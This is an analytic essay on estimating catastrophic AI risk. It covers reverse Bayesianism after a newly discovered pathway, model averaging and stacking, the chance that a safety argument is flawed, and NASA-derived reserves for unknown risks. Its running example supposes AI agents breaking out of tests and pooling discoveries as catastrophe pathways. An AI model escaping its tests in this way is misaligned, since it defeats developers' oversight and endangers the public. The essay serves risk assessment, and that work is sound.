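Economists arrived at the same rule about ratios by another route. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, modelled a person who makes choices under uncertainty and then becomes aware of new possibilities. They assumed that the person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which courses of action are under consideration, and they tied the choices before the discovery to the choices after it with further conditions of consistency. It follows that for any two old possibilities s and t,

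old P(s) ÷ old P(t) = new P(s) ÷ new P(t)

Reverse Bayesianism is so called because the set of possibilities grows, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning evidence rules possibilities out and the set shrinks. Adding a new possibility reduces all the old ones' probabilities by the same proportion.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate the rule with an urn. A gambler believes it holds 70 black marbles and 30 white ones, then sees someone add some red ones. Nobody has touched the black and white marbles, so their ratio should stay at 70 to 30. If the gambler thinks a fifth of the marbles are now red, black falls to 56% and white to 24%.

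The calculation for the developer has the same form. The analyst judges that pathway D has a yearly probability of 0.3%, which leaves 99.7% for everything else, and so multiplies each old figure by 0.997.

| Outcome in a year | Before | After adding D |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through A | 0.2% | 0.1994% |
| Catastrophe through B | 0.2% | 0.1994% |
| Catastrophe through C | 0.1% | 0.0997% |
| Catastrophe through D | not listed | 0.3% |
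| No catastrophe | 99.5% | 99.2015% |
| Any catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.7985% |

Together A, B and C fall from 0.5% to 0.4985%, a change too small to affect any decision. Almost all of D's probability comes from "no catastrophe", because that outcome had almost all the probability before the update. The total probability of catastrophe rises to about 0.80%, still within the 1% limit.

An analyst would get the same 0.7985% by assuming that D is independent of the other pathways, since 1 − 0.995 × 0.997 = 0.007985. For this list, using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that the existence of D has no bearing on A, B or C. The rule also multiplies the old estimates by a number below one, so it can lower them but never raise them, however badly the near-miss reflects on the people who made them.

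The probability of D itself needs another source. The probability of further surprises does too, because the theory allows it to rise or fall after a discovery. Becker and colleagues explain that a discovery may lower it by leaving less to discover, or raise it by reminding people how much is still unknown.

In the working-paper version of their article, Karni and Vierø distinguish two ways in which a person's view of the world can grow. One is a genuine expansion, in which the person discovers a new action or a new consequence. The other is the discovery of a new link between a familiar action and a familiar consequence, so that the person now considers possible an event they once thought impossible. Much of what the July attack revealed looks like a new link, since OpenAI already knew about its parallel test runs and the danger of a break-in.

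### When a discovery is also evidence

The urn example works because the red marbles carry no information about the black and white ones. *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (Becker, 2024) states explicitly that reverse Bayesianism depends on the assumption that new events provide no information about past ones. Critics of the rule deny that it holds in general.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives a counterexample. Someone sees their partner, who was supposedly working late, go into their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The party would explain the visit, so the affair should now look less likely. The new possibility also changes the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones, because the affair should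 look less likely relative to the possibility that the two are simply good friends.

Risk analysts can be in the same position. If some past incidents attributed to pathway B were early cases of D, the estimate for B should be lower, but not the estimate for A. The old estimates may also need to rise. Suppose the 0.2% estimate for pathway A depends on the premise that agents cannot pool their discoveries, and would be 1% without it. If the near-miss reduces the analyst's confidence in that premise to 50%, the estimate for A becomes 0.6%. With B, C and D unchanged, the total is about 1.2%, which is over the limit, while reverse Bayesianism gives 0.80%.

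Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a problem about how to describe the old possibilities. In the example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing from the shower. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are equally probable. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You can keep the old ratio between the probabilities of "the landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing", or between those of "the landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing", but not both if you give the other tenant any chance of being the singer.

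The wording of a risk model can create the same conflict. Before the near-miss, pathway A and "a break-out from a test" each had a probability of 0.2%. Adding D as another kind of break-out lowers A to 0.1994% and raises the combined probability of both kinds to 0.4994%. This preserves the ratio between A and B but changes the ratio between A and break-outs in general. Two teams with identical beliefs could therefore get different answers from the rule if one had written "one agent breaks out" and the other "a break-out".

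Mahtani argues that the rule cannot be saved by applying it only to the most specific possibilities, such as Bob and the landlord, because no plausible restriction of this sort gives the right result in every case. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. This handles a near-miss that refutes an old entry, but it does not obviously help with one that makes an entry's estimate harder to believe without refuting the entry.

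Defenders also reply that the counterexamples combine two changes. First, the analyst only becomes aware of D, and the old ratios hold. Then the analyst learns something, for example that agents pooled their discoveries, and ordinary Bayesian updating on the longer list can change the ratios as much as the evidence warrants. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can separate these steps in general, because when awareness grows, it becomes harder to distinguish old commitments from new ones.

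The reply successfully defends the rule as logic, at least where the two steps can be told apart. But it gives a risk analyst little practical help, because everything of interest now happens in the second step. That step requires hypotheses about whether the estimates for A, B and C were sound, and a probability for the near-miss under each hypothesis, neither of which is in a list of pathways. Both sides can therefore agree that a near-miss may change the old estimates, and that adding an entry and rescaling the rest does not by itself make that change.

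### What people do after a surprise

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the ratios constant. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190. They then estimated the share of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. Next, the experimenters revealed a second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new balls were all worth 15 tokens in some groups and all worth 375 in others. Participants saw one of the new balls, but gave their new estimates without knowing how many had been added.

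Some participants had heard at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". Others had heard that new kinds of ball might be added at any point. These two instructions, combined with the good and bad surprises, made four groups.

Participants lowered their estimates for the two old prizes by an average of 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two hardly moved, with average changes between −0.039 and 0.016 across the groups. Only the group that had a warning and then a good surprise showed a statistically significant change in the ratio, and it averaged just −0.007. But only 68 of the 343 participants with a usable ratio kept it exactly constant. The others raised or lowered it, mostly by small amounts.

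The participants' failure to leave room for surprises is perhaps more relevant to risk models. Their estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so they could have reserved some probability for a prize they had not yet seen. Of the 193 who had been told that new balls might arrive, six did this before the surprise and 27 did afterwards. Becker and colleagues did not ask directly about unseen prizes in this experiment, and many people may simply have made their numbers add up to 100%. Still, the result suggests that a general warning does little to make people set probability aside.

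In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns containing two to four colours. After every draw, they were explicitly asked to estimate how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour seen so far, and how many were of colours not yet seen. Becker and colleagues had planned to recruit 300 participants, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. They made nine comparisons of ratios before and after a new colour appeared, and found no significant change in any of them after correcting for the number of tests.

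This is weaker support for the rule than it appears. In 320 of the 498 cases where a ratio stayed exactly constant, the participant had left both old estimates unchanged, possibly because the screen had a button that filled in the previous answers. Participants may also have had a good reason to leave them unchanged, since someone who takes the new colour's share entirely from the amount set aside for unseen colours doesn't need to adjust the others.

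Participants gave unseen colours a smaller share as they drew more marbles and found more colours, although about a third still expected another colour after the last draw. In conference slides, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) describe this as growing complacent. They also report that when a new colour appeared, participants gave it and any still unseen colours a larger combined share than they had given all unseen colours just before. They link this to a known bias in which people judge a category more probable once its contents are spelled out. A team that has just named pathway D may overrate it for the same reason.

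Both experiments guaranteed the condition that reverse Bayesianism needs, because the old balls or marbles stayed where they were. Becker also pointed out that the test cannot distinguish someone who follows the rule from someone who ignores the surprise, since both keep the ratios constant. A later experiment therefore allowed the make-up of the urns to change, so a surprise could signal that the old proportions no longer held. The published study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that participants still kept to the ratios when the new world contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one.

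Bossaerts and Vizard (2026), in *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, have registered a further laboratory study, in which people report their beliefs and later receive clarifying information. Such experiments describe how people revise their beliefs but cannot settle how an analyst should. Still, the participants abandoned the old ratios in the kind of situation where the critics say one should. An AI developer is often in that situation because it keeps replacing the models that its estimates describe. The experimenters could assure their participants that the contents of the old urn were unchanged, but nobody can give a developer the equivalent assurance about its models.

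## Does averaging over several models cover what all of them omit?

An analyst who doubts the form of one risk model can build several and average their results. This standard remedy for structural uncertainty works well when the models disagree, but it gives no probability to a mechanism that every model omits. Another approach is to estimate the chance that the whole analysis is flawed. That estimate can cover omissions, but it is hard to support.

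### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats each model as a hypothesis about the world. For models M₁, M₂ and so on, the probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X | data) = Σₖ P(X | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

The first factor is the probability of the catastrophe according to model k. The second is the model's weight, the probability that model k is the true one. Bayes' theorem gives the weights, with the models as the hypotheses, so a model gains weight if it made the observed data more probable than the other models did. The weights always sum to one.

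Suppose the invented developer's model puts the yearly risk at 0.5%. An outside team uses the same three pathways but trusts the safeguards less, and arrives at 0.8%. With equal weights, the average is 0.65%. Then a serious incident happens through pathway B. The developer's model had given this a 2% chance that year, and the outside team's model had given it 4%, so the weights become one third and two thirds. If the estimates inside each model stay the same, the average rises to 0.70%.

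No choice of weights can push the average above 0.8%. Neither model includes mechanism D, so D's probability in the average is zero. If D adds 0.3% a year, the two models should have given 0.8% and 1.1%, with an equal-weight average of 0.95%. The average is 0.3 percentage points too low whatever the weights are.

A third model that included D would help. If it had a weight of 5% and gave D a yearly probability of 0.3%, D would enter the average at 0.015%. After a near-miss through D, all the weight would shift to this model, because only it included D. The average would then also use its figures for A, B and C, although the incident may have provided no evidence about them. So averaging can cover a failure mode that some models omit, but only if somebody has built a model that includes it, and teams with the same training and methods are likely to omit the same things.

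### Where averaging helps

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, shows how much an analyst can lose by settling on a single best model. In 1980, a 43-person working group that met at Stanford University ran ten economic models under each of twelve scenarios to forecast the price of oil. Under the "reference" scenario, which the group described as a plausible median case, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of roughly $27 to $51 across the models. The actual price was about $13.

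Draper reworked the forecast using only information available in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32%, divided the rest among the other eleven, and allowed for error in each model's predictions. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. The true price, about $13, was still outside that range and just below the first percentile of $14. But averaging made such a price look unlikely instead of impossible, and Draper argues that decision-makers who had seen the wider range would have hedged more. One of the neglected scenarios was rather like what happened, and averaging could give it weight because the working group had already written it down.

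His other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber O-rings failed in a joint of a booster rocket. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C), and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper averaged six models of how the chance of O-ring erosion depends on temperature and other conditions. Five of them fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, yet at 31°F their mean estimates for the chance of erosion at a joint ranged from 54% to 97%. A previous analysis based on one model had given a mean of 88% and a 90% interval of 50% to 100%. Averaging gave the same mean but widened the interval to 33% to 100%. The launch looked unacceptably dangerous either way, but the single-model analysis had understated the uncertainty at 31°F.

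All six models assumed that the joints failed independently, so averaging them could not reveal whether that assumption was wrong. Draper acknowledges that, in general, averaging cannot protect against something totally unexpected. He asks how much probability a forecaster should have reserved for an event like the 1973 oil embargo several years before it occurred, and answers that this problem "has no solution".

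An analyst cannot solve this problem by including every possible model, either. A fully general model of ten yes-or-no observations has 1,023 free parameters, and ten observations cannot show which values are plausible. Draper concludes that most conceivable models must start with a probability of zero, which updating cannot raise.

### When every model is wrong

The statisticians Bernardo and Smith, in their textbook *Bayesian Theory*, classify problems by how the true model relates to the list of models being considered. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one it is. In an M-complete problem, it is not on the list, and the analyst uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down.

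AI risk models belong in the M-open class. Few people would claim that three pathways, or Anthropic's eight, are the whole truth, and nobody can write out the complete version. Bayesian model averaging suits M-closed problems, where one of the candidate models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that in other problems the weight eventually settles on the single model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a model predicts the data than the true process would.

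They illustrate this with numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The analyst's eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all eight are wrong. If the data average exactly 3.4 and the candidates start with equal weights, the model centred on 3 has a weight of about 73% after 10 observations and 99.995% after 100. An analyst who reads the weight as the probability that a model is true would by then be almost certain that a false model is true.

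The weights don't show whether all the models omit something, because they only compare the models with one another. Suppose the data had a probability of one in a million under the first model and one in a billion under the second. With equal starting weights, the first model gets 99.9% of the total weight. It would get the same share if the probabilities were one in ten and one in ten thousand. Both models predicted the data terribly in the first case, but that shared failure cancels out when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

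When every model omits the same pathway, the model that best fits the data can still mislead a developer. Suppose the developer's model expects two serious incidents a year through pathways A, B and C, and the outside team's model expects four. The true rate through those pathways is two, but pathway D, which neither model includes, causes another three a year. The analysts record only the number of incidents, and after five years they have counted 25. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate), the odds shift by a factor of about 1,500 towards the outside team's model. The developer's model loses nearly all its weight, even though it was right about A, B and C and the outside team's model overstates them.

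A direct check of the winning model would probably not expose the problem. Its expected count is 20 incidents in five years, which gives about a 16% chance of 25 or more, and few analysts would find that alarming. They would find D only by reading how each incident happened.

### What stacking changes

Stacking is another way to choose the weights. It looks for the mixture of models that predicts best, rather than for the model that is true. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the computer leaves out one observation at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model assigns to the missing observation. It then chooses the weights that maximize the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the mixture assigns to the missing observations.

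In the bell-curve example, stacking keeps a mixture of neighbouring models, whereas Bayesian averaging would settle on one. Stacking predicted better except in very small samples. It is also less affected by near-duplicate models. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model centred on 4, Bayesian averaging gave that model more and more weight and predicted worse, while stacking hardly changed. This matters if several AI risk teams produce almost the same model, because simple averaging would count their agreement as independent support.

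The mixture still contains only what its component models contain. Yao and colleagues note that no method of combining their eight models can recover the true curve. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a theoretical justification for choosing models by this kind of cross-checking outside M-closed problems, but the justification concerns how well the listed models predict. For the developer's two models, a stacked estimate must also lie between 0.5% and 0.8%, with D at zero.

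Stacking can even do harm when the event of interest has never happened. After ten years without a catastrophe, stacking puts all the weight on the 0.5% model, because the mixture with the lowest risk predicted that record best. Bayesian averaging raises that model's weight only from 50% to about 51%, because the two models gave the record almost the same probability. Yao and colleagues warn that stacking can be unstable in small samples, and a record with no catastrophes is an extreme case.

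### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a different question. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

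The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

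The formula resembles an average over two models, but "the argument is flawed" is not a worked-out model with its own pathways, so its contribution can exceed anything the analysts calculated. The possibility of a flawed argument is also broader than the catch-all hypothesis, because it covers mistakes in the estimates for listed pathways as well as missing pathways.

For the hypothetical developer, P(X | A) is 0.5%. If P(A) is 0.9 and P(X | not A) is 3%, the total is 0.45% + 0.30% = 0.75%, which is within the 1% limit. If P(X | not A) is 10%, the total is 0.45% + 1.00% = 1.45%, which exceeds it. The table shows how the result changes with P(A), the confidence in the argument. A near-miss that occurs through a mechanism missing from the risk model is a reason to lower that confidence.

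| Chance that the argument is sound | Total risk if P(X given not A) is 3% | Total risk if it is 10% | Value at which the total reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.525% | 0.595% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.75% | 1.45% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.25% | 3.35% | 2.2% |

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. They consider the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude because it leaves out failures of theory and plain mistakes.

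A missing failure mode is usually a failure of the model, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to get a rough rate of flawed arguments. A study of the biomedical database MEDLINE found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 per 100,000 papers. It estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound for serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. For arithmetic errors, they used hospital records, where 1 to 2% of drug administrations involved a dose error. They judged that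 one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

These rates show that a one-in-a-billion chance of error is far too low an estimate for any long argument. But they are a poor guide to the chance that an AI risk report is wrong, because a wrong dose and a missing pathway are different kinds of error, and a paper is retracted only if somebody notices the flaw. The 10% chance of failure in the developer's example is much higher than the retraction rates, but the analysts' task is also harder, since they must list every way a new technology could cause a catastrophe.

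### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strange matter" able to convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put this risk below two in a billion per year of operation, drawing on the fact that stars survive constant bombardment by cosmic rays. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

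The safety case had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody could observe a planet that had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The new bound was lower than the old one, so finding the flaw gave no reason to think the collider more dangerous. An argument can fail while its conclusion remains true, so P(X | not A) may be very small even when P(not A) is not.

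The Large Hadron Collider at the European laboratory CERN raised a similar worry about black holes. Its defenders offered a layered argument. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

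Ord and colleagues still found the case incomplete. For illustration, they set the acceptable harm at 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the product of P(not A) and P(X | not A) must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, though they admitted that people have very little idea what the figure should be. They concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

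Physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the layered argument, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number assumes the physics is right. Nobody can be that confident overall, because the chance that the estimate itself is wrong is vastly larger.

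### Is the extra number invented?

The developer's total depends heavily on P(X | not A), which nobody has measured, and the choice between 3% and 10% decides whether the total passes the limit. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a similar step in debates about the far future, where people give an implausible claim a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and then rely on the enormous stakes to make the claim important. He argues that such a probability needs extended argument. There are nearly always more claims with high stakes and low probability, and giving each of them 1% by default would soon lead to absurd conclusions.

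Ord and colleagues considered a version of this worry: their method might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since no argument can completely exclude disaster. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two possibilities cancel. An AI developer cannot assume the possibilities cancel after a near-miss, because the developer now knows that at least one unlisted mechanism exists. But the incident does not justify 3% or 10% in particular.

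It is also unclear in general whether doubt about an argument should raise an estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, whose lottery ticket has a tiny calculated chance of winning. The calculation might be wrong because the lottery is fixed, but that is no reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour. Ord and colleagues answer that when P(X | A) is extremely low, almost any alternative value is higher. This answer is weaker for the developer, whose estimate of 0.5% is not extremely low. If the flaw were that the analysts had been too pessimistic and the real figure was 0.2%, the total would fall to 0.47%. However, if the flaw is a missing pathway to catastrophe, correcting it can only add to the risk.

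A developer who leaves the number out and reports 0.5% as the total risk assumes either that the argument is certainly sound or that the catastrophe would be just as unlikely if it were flawed. Either assumption needs support too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), discussing AI and the Challenger launch, argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgments. They have no alternative when they must make a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to use a rough number, but it doesn't help a developer decide which number to use.

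Thorstad's demand for argument is most useful when it makes the analyst specify what kind of flaw P(X | not A) represents. If the flaw is a single missing pathway like D, which adds 0.3% a year, P(X | not A) is 0.8% and the total is only 0.53%. For P(X | not A) to be 3%, the real risk must be six times the listed risk, and for 10% it must be twenty times. One overlooked pathway could be that dangerous, but a false assumption behind several estimates is a more likely cause. In the earlier example, dropping the premise that agents cannot pool their discoveries raised the estimate for pathway A fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. If all three pathways depended on that premise to the same degree, P(X | not A) would be 2.5%.

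A threshold for P(X | not A) is easier to discuss than its exact value. With P(A) at 0.9, the developer exceeds the limit only if P(X | not A) is above 5.5%, eleven times the listed risk. Reviewers can look for assumptions whose failure would raise the risk that much. A second, independent safety argument would also help. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But two arguments that rely on the same tests of the same AI system would not be independent, and the chance that both are flawed could remain close to 10%.

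## How large a reserve for unknown failure modes does past experience support?

The hypothetical developer cannot tell from a list of pathways how much risk its analysis has missed, but the history of other technologies might help it estimate the amount. Analysts in spaceflight and nuclear power recorded risk estimates decades ago, and later accidents give some idea of how far those estimates fell short. The most detailed comparison suggests that a new and complex system typically carries about four times as much unlisted or underestimated risk as known risk. With a reserve of that size, the developer's yearly risk total would be 2.5% instead of 0.5%. However, the evidence comes mostly from rockets, and much of it concerns failures that engineers already knew about.

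In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett noted that space projects routinely keep reserves of money, time and mass, while NASA's policies required no reserve for the calculated probability of losing a crew. In its report for 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the real risk of early flights on the agency's new rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than calculated.

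### The Shuttle in hindsight

NASA had no full risk model of the Space Shuttle when it first flew in 1981, so Benjamin and colleagues had to reconstruct what one would have shown. They used *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which took the Shuttle risk model then in use, including lessons from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and applied it to the spacecraft as it was at earlier dates. In hindsight, the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew.

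To estimate what analysts could have known, Benjamin and colleagues lowered the risk figures for two causes, debris striking the Shuttle during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. They used the much lower values from the modern model of the repaired Shuttle, as if neither accident had happened. This cut the estimated risk of the first flight to about 1 in 42. The difference between the estimates with and without hindsight represents the risk that the accidents later revealed. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the estimate with hindsight was about five times the estimate without it. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times as high.

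The fivefold gap depends on an assumption about a hypothetical analyst. Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle. A careful analyst in 1986 might therefore have given these causes higher values than Benjamin and colleagues did, which would narrow the gap.

Some of the estimates people actually made were much worse. In 1982, the consultancy J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgment to put the risk of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which was too low by a factor of 80 to 800 compared with 1 in 12. A year later, R. K. Weatherwax drew more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35, which was too low by a factor of only three. The ratio of five therefore applies to a thorough analysis, and estimates based on judgment alone can be too low by a much larger factor.

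### Rockets and reactors

Rockets provide many more failures to count. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems introduced in that period. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that were among the first five for their system failed (28%). Across all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems, the failure rate was about 7%.

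Part of that improvement came from better control of known faults, so the fourfold drop overstates the unknown risk. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate known from unknown risk for three families of rockets. For the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, developed in a hurry early in the Cold War, they estimated that the total early risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, the ratio was about three. For Delta, the total was roughly equal to the known risk, because its designers had started from Thor, an older rocket, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year.

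These ratios are less certain than the Shuttle's. Nobody had built a risk model for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the record of failures. They calculated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas took 19 launches, a failure rate of 53%. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower early rates.

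The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per nuclear reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that the real risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the estimate.

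Three accidents are too few to give a precise ratio. If core melts occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.8 to 12 times the 1975 estimate. The tenfold figure also comes from a period chosen to include the first two accidents and little of the quieter time that followed. The 1975 study concerned American plants, where only one of the three accidents happened.

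The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island, poor diagnostic equipment in the control room kept operators from understanding what was happening, and the 1975 study had not allowed for this. Operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions that risk models of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. That leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 prediction.

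In this case, two accidents happened through failure modes missing from the model, but they did not show that the estimates for the listed pathways were wrong. A single accident only very weakly confirms those estimates. Still, the case separates the error of omitting pathways from the error of misestimating the listed ones, which the Shuttle comparison mixes together.

Benjamin and colleagues found similar ratios in less direct evidence. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for US Army equipment. They assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2 in each case, which left ratios of about 6 and 3.

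### The table of reserves

Benjamin and colleagues also reviewed the literature on accidents to find out what makes unknown risk large. They identified three kinds of cause:

- **Design:** complex interactions between parts, new technology, and designs scaled beyond what engineers understand.
- **Organisation:** managers who do not put safety first, rigid hierarchies, and responsibility split among suppliers without enough oversight.
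- **Schedule and budget:** pressure to meet deadlines and cost targets. One method of rating human error puts the effect of a constant shortage of time at a factor of five.

They turned these causes into a table of suggested reserves. The last two columns below apply the reserves to the invented developer, which has a known risk of 0.5% a year and a risk limit of 1%. "New technology" here includes new combinations of existing technology, scaling beyond what engineers understand, and tight coupling, in which a fault in one part quickly affects others.

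| Reserve, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main historical basis | Developer's total risk | Highest known risk that meets the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights | 1.0% | 0.5% |
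| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the repairs made after Columbia | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 2.5% | 0.2% |
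| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights | 5.0% | 0.1% |

(The original wording of the Atlas row also includes new technology, but this is probably a misprint for its absence.)

The table contains rounded judgments, and Benjamin and colleagues say it is not meant to be prescriptive. The Delta row, for example, is more cautious than their data, which showed no early gap between total and known risk for that rocket.

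If the known risk is K and the reserve is r times as large, the total risk is K × (1 + r). To meet the 1% limit with a reserve ratio of four, the developer must reduce its known risk to 1% ÷ 5 = 0.2%. Either pathway A or pathway B alone would use up that 0.2%. With a reserve ratio of one, the developer's present known risk of 0.5% would just meet the limit, so whether it may go ahead depends on which row is chosen.

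It therefore matters who sets the reserve. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) proposed that the organisation building a system should show that its known risk is below the ceiling, while the level of management above it should justify the reserve used to set that ceiling. A developer that sets its own reserve would have to judge whether its managers put schedule ahead of safety.

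The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) has since turned the idea into a simple rule for dividing a limit among individual risks. With N significant known risks and a reserve of r times their sum, each risk should be no larger than the limit divided by N × (1 + r). In the handbook's example, a mission has a 10% limit on the risk of exceeding its budget, three known risks and a 50% reserve, so each risk may be at most 10% ÷ 4.5, or about 2.2%. The same 50% reserve would allow 0.22% for each of the developer's three pathways, and all three would pass. If the reserve were instead four times the sum of the known risks, the maximum would fall to 0.067% each, and all three would fail.

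### Why the reserve is a multiple

Benjamin and colleagues made the reserve a multiple of known risk, rather than a fixed amount of probability, because safety measures often work against more than the danger that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could find damage from small meteoroids and orbiting debris. If most safety measures are this general, known and unknown risk will fall together.

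They accept that a narrow repair does not reduce the risk from unlisted failures, so the multiple is misleading in that case. Suppose the developer fixes the one weakness behind pathway B, cutting its risk from 0.2% to 0.02%. The known risk falls by 0.18 percentage points, but with a reserve ratio of four, the calculated total falls by 0.9 points, from 2.5% to 1.6%, even though the repair did nothing about unlisted failures. Leaving a pathway out of the model by mistake would lower the total in the same way.

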